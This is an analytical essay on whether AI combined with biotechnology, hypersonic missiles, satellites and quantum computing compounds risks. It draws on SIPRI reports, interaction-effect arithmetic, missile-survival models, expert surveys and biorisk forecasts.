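# Does combining AI with biotechnology, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and space systems compound the risks?

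## What the claim means, and what SIPRI's "Bio Plus X" report said

Technological convergence is the process by which separate technologies come to draw on or enable one another. In arms control, the term usually goes with the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) makes other powerful technologies more dangerous, a view held by many researchers, official commissions and campaign groups. Their lists of these technologies nearly always include biotechnology, and often quantum computing (which uses quantum physics to solve some problems that are too hard for ordinary computers), hypersonic missiles (which manoeuvre within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound) and military satellites. Some go further and hold that the risks compound, meaning that AI and biotechnology together are more dangerous than the sum of their separate dangers. Critics answer that each of these risks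 is already a forecast, and that such warnings add one speculation to another.

The nuclear side of the debate is about strategic stability, which exists when neither rival has a rational incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to enlarge its arsenal (arms race stability). Crisis stability depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could hit back. A government that doubts its submarines would survive may feel pressed to fire early on an ambiguous radar warning that it could otherwise wait out.

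The biological risks centre on dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both peaceful and hostile ends. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset but may also lower the barriers to a harmful experiment. If governments banned such a system, they would also lose its medical benefits.

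### Compounding as an interaction effect

A list of dangerous technologies does not show compounding. If AI adds some risk and cheap gene synthesis adds some more, a world with both is riskier than a world with one, but that is ordinary addition. Compounding requires a further part of the risk, which appears only when the two technologies are present together. Statisticians call this an interaction effect. For technologies A and B it is

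I = R(both) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither)

where R is the probability of one specified harm over one specified period. The last term corrects for double counting, since the risk with A only and the risk with B only each include the background risk. Another way to read the formula is that I equals what A adds when B is present, minus what A adds when B is absent. If I is positive the risks compound, and if it is zero they merely add up.

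Suppose that a task has two steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success, so the chance of completing it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Tool A raises the first step's chance to 0.5, and tool B does the same for the second. Either tool alone raises the chance of completing the task to 0.05, a gain of 0.04. Adding both gains to the original 0.01 gives 0.09, but someone with both tools succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the interaction, and it makes up nearly two-thirds of the final risk. If one tool raises the first step's chance by *a* and the other raises the second's by *b*, the interaction is *a* × *b*, here 0.4 × 0.4.

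| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, one tool for each | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.16 |
| The same, plus a third step stuck at 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | +0.0016 |
| Two tools that do the same job | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

On a multiplicative scale, the first row shows no interaction. Each tool multiplies the chance of success by five, and the pair multiplies it by twenty-five, which is just the product of the two separate effects. A person who says that the risks compound and a person who says that each technology contributes its usual factor may therefore be describing the same facts. The additive scale is more useful for policy because it shows how many extra disasters to expect.

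The second row matters a great deal for biological weapons. The interaction is still positive and the ratio is still twenty-five, but the total is only a quarter of one per cent because neither tool helps with the hardest step. That step is usually thought to be acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI catastrophes in general, arguing that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway. In the third row, both tools improve the first step, and someone who has one gains nothing from the other.

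"Neither" also needs a baseline. The useful comparison is between recent advances and the older state of the art. For example, does AI add more danger now that gene synthesis is cheap than it would have added when gene synthesis was expensive? No one can start an epidemic without biology, or a nuclear war without nuclear weapons. If the baseline were a world without biology, any effect of AI on epidemics would count as an interaction, and the claim would be trivially true.

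Compounding is built into some risk formulas. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard one from national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three factors at once. If each factor doubled, the risk would rise eightfold. But any two factors that rise together in a product give a positive interaction, whatever they are. Someone who claims that the risks compound therefore has to show that the real quantities multiply.

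### What "Bio Plus X" found

*Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, March 2019) examines the convergence of biotechnology with 3D printing, AI and robotics, which are the "X" in its title. It was published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control. SIPRI announced the report on 14 March 2019 in a press release, *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons*, though some accounts date the report to 2024. The report does not cover quantum computing, hypersonic missiles or space systems, so it does not support claims about them. It draws on interviews, expert briefing papers and published literature, and its authors ran no experiments.

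"Bio Plus X" notes that convergence has no agreed definition. It defines convergence as a process in which technologies and scientific practice intersect, interact and align to different degrees as they move closer together. Chemistry and biology are far along this spectrum, while other fields overlap only in particular applications, such as bioprinting, which combines 3D printing with the engineering of living tissue. Under this definition, technologies can converge without merging and without their interaction adding any risk.

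3D printing is the weakest case. Brockmann and colleagues consider printed laboratory equipment, printed tissue for testing biological agents, and printed parts for drones that might deliver the agents. They judge the risk of proliferation "moderate". Buyers can already get much of the equipment online, animal testing is more accessible than testing on printed tissue, and no state would struggle to make a spray tank. This is close to the third row of the table, because printing mostly gives attackers another way to get things they could obtain anyway.

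AI's effect on the risk depends much more on the state of biology. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without being given explicit rules, could in theory help an attacker choose mutations that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Such a design is useless without the means to build the organism, and cheap gene synthesis is of limited use to someone who does not know what to build. As in the two-step example, a positive interaction is therefore plausible. The authors also describe a third step, turning DNA into a viable virus and producing it at scale, which takes expertise that most terrorist groups lack.

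"Bio Plus X" also discusses weapons that would harm only people with particular genes. Identifying a target would take both AI and large collections of genomic data. But the report finds no urgent or major risk, because anyone who wants to kill a particular person or group can use firearms or poison.

Robotics affects both laboratory work and the delivery of biological agents. "Bio Plus X" cites a US National Academies of Sciences report that says automated tools can produce and screen hundreds of thousands of genetic variants within weeks. Cheap drones could carry an agent to its target, though preparing an agent that would survive the trip remains difficult. In 2019, "Bio Plus X" reported no known case of anyone using a drone to disperse a weaponised biological agent.

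Brockmann and colleagues then name four risks that all three technologies share:

- They can automate steps in developing or producing a weapon that used to need a trained person.
- They could make the use of biological weapons more targeted.
- They expose digital biological data and machine settings to theft and tampering.
- They are hard to control, because civilian firms lead their development and files cross borders more easily than goods.

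Shared risks are different from joint risks, however, because three technologies can each make a weapon easier to build without making the others more dangerous. Brockmann said in SIPRI's press release that each could help "in its own way". Most of the report likewise pairs biology with one technology at a time and describes what that technology might contribute. It never estimates what the technology would have contributed without the recent advances in biology.

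"Bio Plus X" is also more cautious than the phrase "compounding risks" suggests. It gives reasons "not to exaggerate the risk": automation simplifies only some of the operations that a weapon requires, and the need for expertise in the rest still stops most actors. It adds that the same technologies could speed up the detection of outbreaks and help officials manage them.

The argument about combinations is stronger for governance. "Bio Plus X" observes that treaties and export control regimes interact with each other much less than the technologies they cover. A control list may include a laser from a 3D printer because of its use in conventional weapons, even though the officials who wrote the entry gave little thought to biological weapons. This kind of gap arises only when two technologies are used together. The report therefore recommends that governments set up "Biology Plus X" working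 groups that bring together ministries and export licensing authorities. It also recommends a scientific advisory board with experts from many fields for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It says companies that sell automated laboratory services should agree on security standards and build up lists of trusted customers.

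### Cloud laboratories and SIPRI's later work

The clearest combination in the 2019 report is the cloud laboratory, a robotic laboratory that customers operate over the internet. Its robots produce far more data than a person can read, and AI can analyse the data and suggest what to try next. In April 2018 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency gave two companies, Transcriptic and Ginkgo Bioworks, a contract to engineer biological systems this way. Robots can test the AI's suggestions without waiting for a person to do the bench work, and AI can propose experiments that people would otherwise have to design. The combination meets the condition for a positive interaction because each technology helps with a step that the other does not.

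*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, May 2025) studies this case in detail. A customer plans an experiment in the provider's software, which turns the plan into machine instructions. The customer sends in samples or uses the provider's stock, robots do the work, and the results appear online, often quickly enough for the customer to adjust the experiment as it runs. In the most advanced version, which some call a self-driving laboratory, AI plans, runs, analyses and repeats experiments until it reaches a goal a person has set.

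The authors think a cloud laboratory could significantly increase the capacity of a state with a small research team and poor facilities to develop weapons, and that a covert programme could hide behind a university's account. A non-state group could manage with fewer qualified people and less time. But they think the service would probably help only with development and testing. Making large quantities would probably attract attention, and scaling up production and turning an agent into a weapon remain serious hurdles. As of May 2025, customers also still needed laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and anticipate where it would fail. Here again the last step remains difficult, but the authors accept that cloud laboratories lower some barriers of tacit knowledge, so which step is hardest may change. Later trials of AI help for novices are relevant to this.

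The two SIPRI studies also differ in emphasis on screening. The 2019 study treated it as somewhat reassuring that cloud laboratories required customers to have a formal affiliation with a company or university. The 2025 paper describes similar sign-up rules but warns that limited screening might not deter a motivated customer who can conceal their identity and purpose. The law is also unsettled, because sending a listed pathogen to a laboratory abroad may count as an export that needs a licence, while the data that comes back may be exempt from control as basic scientific research. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that the European Union assess the risks of cloud laboratories, and that the Australia Group, an informal group of governments coordinating export controls on chemical and biological items, work out how licensing applies to these laboratories.

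SIPRI's next major report on the subject, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, March 2026), asks how AI and distributed ledgers (shared records that reveal tampering) could support the ban on biological weapons. AI might flag odd patterns in laboratory records, help exporters classify sensitive goods, or catch inconsistencies in a government's reports. If it did these things well, combining AI with biotechnology would lower some risks, and an estimate of I would have to include that reduction. But Smith and colleagues found that nobody had yet used such tools for reporting under the convention, and they call proposals for AI-based verification largely untested.

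SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter by Filippa Lentzos, records that members of the Biological Weapons Convention ended 2025 in procedural deadlock. Lentzos writes that AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are together expanding the scale, speed and accessibility of the life sciences, increasing both the benefits and the dangers. This is a judgement about the direction of change, and Lentzos does not estimate how much of the change comes from combining the technologies.

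### The wider claims

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a much broader claim. Its policy page *AI Convergence* describes AI as "uniquely capable" of integrating with other technologies and amplifying their risks. On biology, the institute argues that AI can help to identify what makes a pathogen harmful, and that language models give many more people access to hazardous information. On nuclear weapons, it points to command systems, surveillance, cyberattack and disinformation. Each of these examples pairs AI with only one other field. The page doesn't show, say, a biological advance making a nuclear danger worse. It also doesn't compare AI with older general-purpose technologies such as computing, which seems necessary to support the claim that AI is "uniquely" capable.

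The institute also funded *Converging Risks*, in which the Federation of American Scientists attributes AI risk to interactions between increasingly capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them. Because this claim is about machines and organisations, it could be right even if no two technologies ever compounded each other's risks. The federation also describes the sceptics' "mirage" view, which holds that AI is overhyped and that the hype itself distracts policymakers.

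Scholars of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's long-term potential, use the related idea of a risk factor, which raises the chance of a catastrophe without causing it directly, much as high blood pressure raises the chance of a stroke. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies this idea to nuclear war, arguing that an uncontrolled AI arms race between two nuclear states could increase tension between them and make a first strike more likely. Because the mechanism is political, it could operate even if AI had no connection to the weapons, and a race over another prized technology might do similar damage.

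MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most ambitious argument. They estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research would accelerate sharply, and the world might see a century of technological progress in under a decade. Dangerous inventions would then arrive close together. The dangers they list include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place.

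Most of this makes AI a common cause of many dangers, which may add up without making each other worse. A few could combine directly. Atomically precise manufacturing, if it ever worked, could produce the other weapons on the list, and a tiny drone could carry a pathogen. The more interesting possibility is that several dangers could overload governments at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology and events of the twentieth century moving ten times as fast while people think no faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If the same few officials must deal with a new pathogen and a new weapon in the same month, each may be more dangerous than it would have been alone, even though the two have no technical connection.

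That would be an interaction in the strict sense, and it is probably the best argument for compounding across technologies as different as these. Growth figures support the predicted acceleration, though it depends on AI replacing human researchers on a large scale. The claim that faster technology leads to worse decisions has weaker support, from historical analogy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, but they also think the order in which technologies arrive matters. They urge governments to bring forward protective technologies, such as germ-killing ultraviolet light for indoor spaces and systems that track new pathogens.

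## What theory and physics say about AI with missiles, satellites and quantum computers

Two unrelated technologies may become more dangerous together if they overload the same officials. Nuclear strategists worry about a more direct connection, in which each technology supplies one step of a surprise attack. Satellites photograph the countryside, AI finds the trucks carrying nuclear missiles, and fast, accurate missiles hit the trucks before they can drive away. Meanwhile, attacks on the defender's satellites and command systems keep its leaders from seeing what is happening or ordering a counterattack.

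Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe much of this chain in their *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review*. They think it could put even mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk". Part of the worry is that the attacking weapons need not be nuclear, because an attacker might expect the defender to hesitate before answering a conventional strike with nuclear weapons.

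### Fifty mobile launchers

Suppose a country keeps its nuclear missiles on 50 mobile launchers. An attacker has a chance *q* of finding each launcher and a chance *k* of destroying each one it finds, independently of the others. The expected number of surviving launchers is then 50(1 − *qk*).

| Chance of locating (*q*) | Chance of destroying (*k*) | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
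|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 27.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 27.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

If only one of the two chances rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the defender loses 10 more launchers, but if both rise, it loses 28 more. The 8 beyond the sum of the separate increases are the interaction effect (50 × 0.4 × 0.4), so on this measure the effects of AI and fast missiles compound.

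An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation altogether will care more about the last column, because one surviving missile could destroy a city. With both chances at 0.9, the attacker has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of destroying every launcher, and a less than 1 per cent chance of leaving three or fewer. Even with both at 0.99, the attack is more likely to leave at least one launcher than to destroy them all.

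Some governments have a more modest aim, which strategists call damage limitation. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists three ways to pursue it: destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, shoot down those that are launched, and disrupt the order to fire. A missile defence that could never stop 37 missiles might stop most of 9. For a government that combines these methods, the drop in the number of missiles expected to survive matters a great deal, even if a perfect strike is still impossible.

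Independence is also a strong assumption. The attacker would probably use the same image-recognition software to look for all 50 launchers, so one flaw could spoil the whole search. In the extreme case, the attacker locates either every launcher or none, and then destroys either all of them or none. With both chances at 0.9, the expected number of survivors is still 9.5, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises to 0.81. Otherwise, all 50 survive. The real chance of destroying them all lies somewhere between the independent and extreme cases, and the attacker can't find out where without attacking. That uncertainty ought to deter a cautious government, though perhaps not an overconfident one.

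The defender can respond too. Suppose it builds 50 convincing decoys, and the attacker has only 45 missiles, enough for the launchers it expected to find. The attacker now sees 90 apparent targets and wastes half its missiles on decoys, so about 30 launchers survive. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that a defender could also feed false signals to the attacker's sensors or corrupt the data used to train its AI.

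Moving the launchers lowers *k*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, another paper from the roundtable, Horowitz (2026) points out that the attacker must still send each launcher's position to a weapon, and the weapon must reach it. A truck going 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. If satellites kept the truck in view throughout, the attacker could perhaps redirect a manoeuvring missile in flight. In that case, AI and hypersonic weapons would reinforce each other. But the attacker would have to do this for dozens of launchers at once, across a large country, while the defender tried to hide them.

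The calculation leaves out submarines, which would still threaten an attacker that had destroyed every launcher. AI may help to find them. Horowitz mentions sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and a US Navy research effort to train software to track submarines better than people do. He still expects continuous tracking to be difficult because underwater drones carry little power and communicate poorly through water.

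Horowitz adds that these dangers would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has already done so in at least one field, mathematics. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for machines to do mathematical research, and they were doing it by 2026. Batteries and underwater sensors may improve more slowly, though, and software cannot find a submarine without sensor data.

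### Satellites as eyes and as targets

Ellison and colleagues describe swarms of small satellites in low orbit that could gather over an area and follow launchers between hiding places. AI is hardest to replace here, because no team of analysts could keep up with so many images. AI could also help with the attack on the defender's satellites. A US project called Agatha looks for small differences in how satellites behave to tell military ones from commercial ones.

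However, attacking satellites may make the rest of the plan fail. Ellison and colleagues think a government would have little reason to interpret the loss of its early-warning satellites as anything but the start of a first strike. The attack would therefore alert the defender, perhaps in time for it to scatter its launchers. Smashing the satellites may also create debris that wrecks the ones the attacker relies on to watch those launchers. Jamming or hacking the satellites would avoid the debris but still alert the defender.

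A misunderstanding may be more likely than a planned first strike. Trinkunas and Lin note that many satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A commander in a conventional war might disable such a satellite to protect ships or tanks, and the other side might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. This danger comes from combining satellites with nuclear weapons and doesn't depend on AI.

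### Hypersonic missiles and warning time

Many people fear that hypersonic missiles will leave leaders too little time to think. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) contains the typical claim that the spread of these weapons could make general war more likely by speeding up decisions about nuclear defence.

The word "hypersonic" is misleading, because long-range ballistic missiles also fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Hypersonic gliders differ mainly in their path. A rocket launches a glider much as it would a ballistic warhead, but the glider then drops back into the upper atmosphere and coasts for thousands of kilometres, using lift to stay up and turn. Generating lift also creates drag, which slows the glider down.

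Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a hypersonic glider's flight using data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. The simulated glider began its glide at about 6 kilometres a second and lost half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile launched by the same rocket arrived slightly later than the glider when it took the usual energy-saving path, which climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth. On a lower, flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, it arrived well before the glider. Since ballistic missiles can already take the flatter path, gliders do not shorten the minimum warning time over intercontinental distances.

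Gliders do have an advantage against ground radar, because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects until they are close. A warhead 1,000 kilometres up comes into view from more than 3,000 kilometres away, but a glider only within a few hundred. At 3 kilometres a second, a glider would cover the last 600 kilometres in a little over three minutes.

But the United States and Russia also watch from space. Their infrared satellites can detect the rocket's hot exhaust at launch, whether it carries a glider or a ballistic warhead. The air then heats the glider so much that it glows in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that older American satellites could track the glider they modelled for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range, and that newer ones could track it nearly all the way. After the newer satellites lost it, the glider could turn aside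 by at most 200 kilometres, leaving a possible target area about the size of Pennsylvania.

Ellison and colleagues disagree, writing that gliders evade or reduce the first warning from satellites because satellite tracking relies on a normal ballistic path. They give no calculation for this, and a satellite can see a launch whatever path the missile takes afterwards. They are right that gliders shorten radar warning, and a missile that can turn does leave the defender unsure of its target.

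The simulation is also limited because it models the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that Tracy and Wright acknowledge a better design would change their results significantly. Their model agrees closely with earlier work by Acton (2015) in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, giving the HTV-2 a maximum range of 7,630 kilometres against his 7,500. But both studies concern long flights, and the loss of radar warning would matter much more to a country without warning satellites.

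*Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026), also part of the roundtable, describes how the war in Ukraine has tested a related claim, that nobody can stop hypersonic weapons. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, had said there was no defence against them. On 4 May 2023 Ukrainian forces shot down a Russian Kinzhal with an American Patriot system, and twelve days later they shot down six more. Their interceptors were a type from the late 1990s. Ukraine has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept Kinzhals, and by the end of 2024 it had stopped slightly more than a third of Russia's Tsirkons, which are hypersonic cruise missiles.

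Most of the missiles still got through. The Kinzhal also flies only about 500 kilometres after release and may not manoeuvre much, so it is a poor stand-in for an intercontinental glider. Wright and Tracy (2023) found in *Hypersonic Weapons* that a long-range glider must keep up its speed to evade the best current defences within the atmosphere, and that drag makes this harder the further it flies. Defences around the launchers would therefore reduce *k*, though the war provides little evidence of how well anyone could hit a moving nuclear launcher.

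### AI and the time left for judgement

AI can change how much of a missile's flight a government spends working out whether the attack is real, though not how fast the missile flies. Horowitz argues that software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. But he also says that if AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders may fear losing a war before they can make a considered decision. They might then let field commanders fire without asking, or plan to launch at the first warning.

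The benefit also depends on whether people trust the software the right amount. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A warning system based on machine learning would have to train mostly on simulated attacks, and an officer who thought it infallible might not question its report as Petrov did. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when better evidence contradicted it. Horowitz expects this overtrust to be worst while a technology is new. Later, people may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

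AI can therefore give people more time for judgement if militaries use it to check warnings and people keep checking the AI. It will probably leave them less time if militaries use it mainly to fight faster. Hurried people also rely more on machines, so a missile that cut the warning time would make a warning AI's mistakes more dangerous. That would be a true interaction between AI and hypersonic weapons, but it is probably small over intercontinental distances, where hypersonic gliders hardly shorten the warning. It could be larger in a regional war, or if leaders wrongly believe they have no time.

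### Politics and hype

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, thinks that scholars have spent too long on "abstract conjectures about interactions among technologies and weapons systems" and complains that their studies rarely name actual countries. He also rejects the "use it or lose it" argument that a government will fire first if it fears a disarming attack. He argues that a government in a crisis has many other options, all less risky than starting a nuclear war. He thinks it matters more who has the technology, and cites a database of international crises in which Moscow started 13 of its 17 Cold War confrontations with other nuclear powers. Kroenig expects the United States and its allies to use new weapons to protect the existing order, and Russia and China to use them to overturn it.

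The point about other options is good, but some of them, such as letting field commanders decide when to fire, are themselves dangerous. Kroenig's confidence in American intentions is less reassuring, because Moscow and Beijing would have to share it. Hostility makes a government consider a strike, and technology makes the strike look feasible, so politics and technology may also multiply each other's effects. Kroenig's own picture of a future war combines many technologies. Cyberattacks and attacks on satellites blind the defender, AI-controlled swarms of cheap 3D-printed drones overwhelm it, and lasers help to hold the captured ground. He fears that such a regional war might turn nuclear.

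Ellison and colleagues call the debate "often both alarmist and unspecific". They report that in private meetings senior US officials could not name any Chinese military AI programme that worried them. Yet they think new technologies could affect stability in three specific ways: by making a first strike easier, by disrupting command systems, and by changing how states protect their ability to retaliate. They use "interaction effects" to mean the effects of combining new technologies with a strategy of damage limitation, rather than with each other. If they are right, a government could reduce the danger by giving up the strategy, even if it kept the technology.

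The roundtable's contributors are more pessimistic overall, partly because of hype. Trinkunas and Lin argue that governments may adopt riskier nuclear plans because they don't know what the new weapons can do. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) blames American overconfidence partly on rivalry between the armed services and on programme managers who oversell their projects to win funding. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials had called revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021.

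A government that wrongly thinks its launchers are exposed may take the same risks as one whose launchers really are. Horowitz expects the states least sure they could retaliate, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, to be the most tempted by automation. One country's AI surveillance, or even exaggerated claims about it, could therefore push another to put unreliable AI into its own nuclear forces.

Tracy finds that combat tends to reduce hype about weapons, and that Western officials soon treated the Kinzhal as just another missile. But nobody can test a disarming nuclear strike in combat. Ellison and colleagues quote the American strategist Alain Enthoven: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Governments have to guess at *q* and *k*, and at what their rivals believe those values are.

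### Quantum computing

Quantum computing plays only a small part in these arguments. Kroenig gives it one paragraph, mostly about secure communications and codebreaking. A state that could read its rival's messages might use AI to search them for launcher positions, but this is speculation.

The bolder claim that quantum computers will make AI itself far more powerful faces several obstacles. Machine learning usually needs a great deal of ordinary data, and loading a billion numbers into a quantum computer generally takes about a billion steps, which can cancel out the time saved later. Getting the answer out is also hard, because each measurement reveals only a small part of the result. Some apparent speedups have also shrunk. A quantum algorithm for recommending products had seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one until 2018, when the computer scientist Ewin Tang found an ordinary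 algorithm that removed the exponential advantage, given similarly convenient access to the data. Researchers soon "dequantised" several other quantum machine learning algorithms in the same way, though not all of them.

AI's help to quantum computing is more concrete. Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, and software must work out from indirect checks which errors have occurred. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network, did this more accurately than the leading earlier methods on data from a Google quantum processor. If such tools help build a machine that can break today's encryption sooner, the risks of AI and quantum computing would interact, though nobody has measured by how much.

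AI agents have helped people factor larger numbers than before without a quantum computer. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the public record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. According to the article, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors, the standard chips in AI data centres, and ran it on idle machines. It quotes Weis as saying that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of these chips. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are far harder to break.

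## What experts, commissions and governments judge

Researchers cannot run experiments on a nuclear crisis, and they have not measured the risks of most of the combinations that worry strategists. They have therefore asked experts to estimate the dangers, while official commissions and governments have made their own judgements.

### Thirty experts and twelve technologies

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, surveyed 30 experts for the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). They asked about twelve military technologies. Four were uses of AI: command and surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. Two were uses of quantum technology. The others were anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology, which engineers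 new or altered organisms.

In autumn 2021 the experts rated how close each technology was to military use in the United States, Russia and China, and how close it would be in 2030 and 2040. They then scored each technology's likely effects on arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, such as the duty to spare civilians. Scores ran from 0 to 5. Most questions came in pairs, so an expert could say a technology would both lengthen and shorten decision time in a crisis. The survey had 54 questions on each technology, 48 of them with numerical answers, and produced about 8,000 data points.

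The experts judged the overall impact of the twelve technologies to be negative. They expected every technology to weaken at least one of the three things they scored, and six to weaken all three. Anti-satellite weapons scored worst overall. AI and quantum technology for command and surveillance scored best, because the experts thought better information could stop a crisis from escalating by accident. Synthetic biology had by far the worst score on humanitarian principles, since a contagious agent infects soldiers and civilians alike.

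Favaro and colleagues then grouped the technologies using k-means clustering. This method treats each technology's 48 scores as a point in space and starts with a chosen number of centres, in this case five. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these steps until the centres stop moving. The table shows how much harm the experts expected from each group.

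| Cluster | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare; anti-satellite, directed-energy and hypersonic weapons | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| AI for cyber operations, weapons, and command and surveillance | Low to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Physical and cognitive enhancement | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Both uses of quantum technology | Low to medium | Low | Low |
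| Synthetic biology | Medium | Low to medium | High |

The first cluster worried the experts most, although its technologies have almost nothing in common technically. Favaro and colleagues call the overall pattern "negative multiplicity", but it doesn't show that combining technologies compounds the risks. The experts scored one technology at a time, and each cluster contains technologies with similar effects, whether or not anyone would use them together. AI surveillance and hypersonic weapons, which probably do interact, are in different clusters.

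The researchers would have had to ask about combinations of technologies to measure interaction. Twelve technologies make 66 pairs, so an expert answering the same 48 questions about every pair would have given more than 3,000 scores.

Favaro and colleagues do think interaction matters, writing that the technologies' effects could be "simultaneous, interactive, and non-linear". Some of the experts' written comments describe combinations. The experts thought a government would be more likely to use AI disinformation alongside a missile strike or cyberattack than by itself. They also described attacks on satellites as one part of a campaign to blind an enemy to an incoming strike. Favaro and colleagues suggest studying such combinations through tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis.

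Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that they found their 30 experts through their own professional networks and that all were based in Western Europe or North America. Twelve technologies are also few to divide into five clusters. The data had far more questions than technologies, which can make all the technologies look about equally far apart and the clusters meaningless. The researchers checked for this and found that the distances still fell into two distinct groups, but their main measure of how well the clusters separate came out below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best.

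The experts may also have shared some biases. They answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have made engineered pathogens easier to imagine. They expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use by 2040, perhaps because the questionnaire stopped at 2040.

Jamie Withorne, an arms control researcher, takes the criticism further in Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide*. Withorne describes a feedback loop in which inflated assessments alarm risk-averse experts, who then produce more alarming assessments, and uses the IFSH survey as an example. People who have only read about a technology as a problem will tend to rate it as one. This is plausible, but Withorne does not measure the effect. The surveyed experts also saw benefits, expecting six of the twelve technologies to do more good than harm to crisis stability.

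### Forecasts with and without AI

A better design is to ask the same people about the same harm twice, with and without the technology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did something close to this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In their study for the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

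The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent. When the researchers asked the experts to suppose that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5 per cent.

This shows how much the experts think AI adds to the risk given the biology of 2028. Estimating the interaction also requires knowing how much they think the same AI would add with older biology, which the researchers did not ask.

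The questions about safeguards are more relevant. The experts considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. They then supposed that AI companies had protected their models against misuse and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

| | No added safeguards | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 0.4% |
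| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | Assumed to be between 0 and 0.3% |

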